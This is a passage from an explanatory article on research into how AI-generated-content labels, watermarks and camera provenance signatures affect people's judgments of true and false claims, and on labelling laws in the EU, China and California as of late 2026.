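That average combines changes in opposite directions. People who saw labels were better at rejecting false claims with AI images (84.9% compared with 82.1%). But they were also less likely to believe true claims with AI images and more likely to believe false claims with human-made ones. They seem to have treated a label as a sign that the claim was false and a missing label as a sign that it was true.

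That rule was useless by design in this experiment, because half of the claims with AI images were true. The researchers had to rewrite the captions of false posts to get enough true ones, which suggests that true news stories with realistic AI images were uncommon among posts that fact-checkers examine. If most AI news images on a platform accompany false claims, relying on labels will improve accuracy, but it will still make people more vulnerable to old, genuine photographs with false captions.

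The results for text are mixed. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested labels on an article with a representative sample of British adults, and found lower perceived accuracy but few broader effects. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) found that labelled messages were as persuasive as unlabelled ones among 1,601 Americans. According to The Debrief, a study of science posts with more than 400 participants found that labels made false posts seem more credible and correct ones less credible. The result for false posts is the opposite of Höltervennhoff's for false claims with AI images. This may be because readers associate AI with technical expertise. Labels did not make people better at telling true claims from false ones in either study.

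People can misread signatures in a similar way. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) warns that viewers may take a credible record of a picture's origin as proof that its content is true. A signature can show that a particular camera took a photograph of a flood, but it can't show that a caption added later names the right town.

### When labels are wrong

Höltervennhoff's experiment also included a group that saw some wrong labels. In this group, a third of the AI images had no label, and a third of the human-made images had one. A label therefore only doubled the odds that an image was AI-made, whereas in the group with correct labels, every labelled image was AI-made.

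Participants who saw wrong labels were only slightly more likely to suspect errors than those who saw only correct ones. In the group with wrong labels, 72% thought that some AI images lacked a label, compared with 67% in the other group, and 53% thought that some human-made images had one, compared with 49%. Despite these doubts, both groups seem to have relied on the labels. The group with wrong labels rejected fewer false claims with AI images, as expected if people trusted the images whose labels were missing.

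In separate group discussions, many participants said they would lose confidence in labels if they saw mistakes. As in Li's study of AI images, people's stated suspicion did not predict their judgments well. But nobody told the participants how often the labels were wrong, so they could not have known how much to discount them. Höltervennhoff and colleagues call for experiments that state the risk of error, which would show whether people can rely on a label more when it is more accurate.

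### Adoption and law in late 2026

Signed capture records are available but probably still rare. Leica's M11-P was the first consumer camera to make them, according to Darapaneni and colleagues. YouTube adds the words "Captured with a camera" to a video's description when C2PA data support this. If 5% of genuine photographs carry a signature, a missing signature raises the odds that a photograph is AI-made by only about 5%, so for now it is not enough reason to doubt a photograph.

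Fact-checkers already use watermarks. In October 2026, Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Officer Helping Mother Bear Free Her Stuck Cub* (2026) relied on OpenAI's Verify tool, which found a SynthID watermark in a frame from the video. Google DeepMind developed SynthID and OpenAI now uses it, but Google's Gemini recognises the watermark only in content from Google's own tools. A fact-checker may therefore have to try several tools, and a negative result is only weak evidence that a video isn't AI-made. If OpenAI's tools made half of all AI videos and Verify recognised every one, a negative result would only halve the odds that a video is AI-made.

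Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that provide generative AI must put machine-readable marks in its output, and people who use AI professionally to make deepfakes must visibly disclose that they did so. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. People who post for purely personal reasons are exempt, so many deepfakes on social media need no visible disclosure. The EU's Digital Services Act lists prominent marking of deepfakes as one way the largest platforms can reduce risks, but does not require it.

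China's labelling rules took effect in September 2025. According to Pawelczyk's team, they require both visible labels and metadata on all AI-generated content, and they penalise removing labels or labelling human-made work as AI. Indicator lists India, South Korea and Vietnam among the other countries that have approved labelling rules.

California's AI Transparency Act, as amended in 2025 by AB 853, imposes duties on large AI providers from 2 August 2026. From 2027, large platforms must tell users when a file carries provenance data and must not knowingly strip that data where keeping it is technically feasible. Cameras and phones first produced for sale in the state from 2028 must embed a provenance record by default, though users can turn this off.

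These laws should increase the share of AI items that carry a mark, but creators have a reason to resist. Copenhagen Business School's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* reports that disclosure can reduce a post's audience. Creators add about 40% of the labels on Instagram and TikTok, so coverage depends partly on whether they will accept a smaller audience. California's camera rule would instead raise the share of genuine items that carry a signature. As people replace their phones, the lack of a signature will become stronger evidence that a photograph is AI-generated. This will also count against genuine photographs taken on an old phone or with the record turned off for safety.
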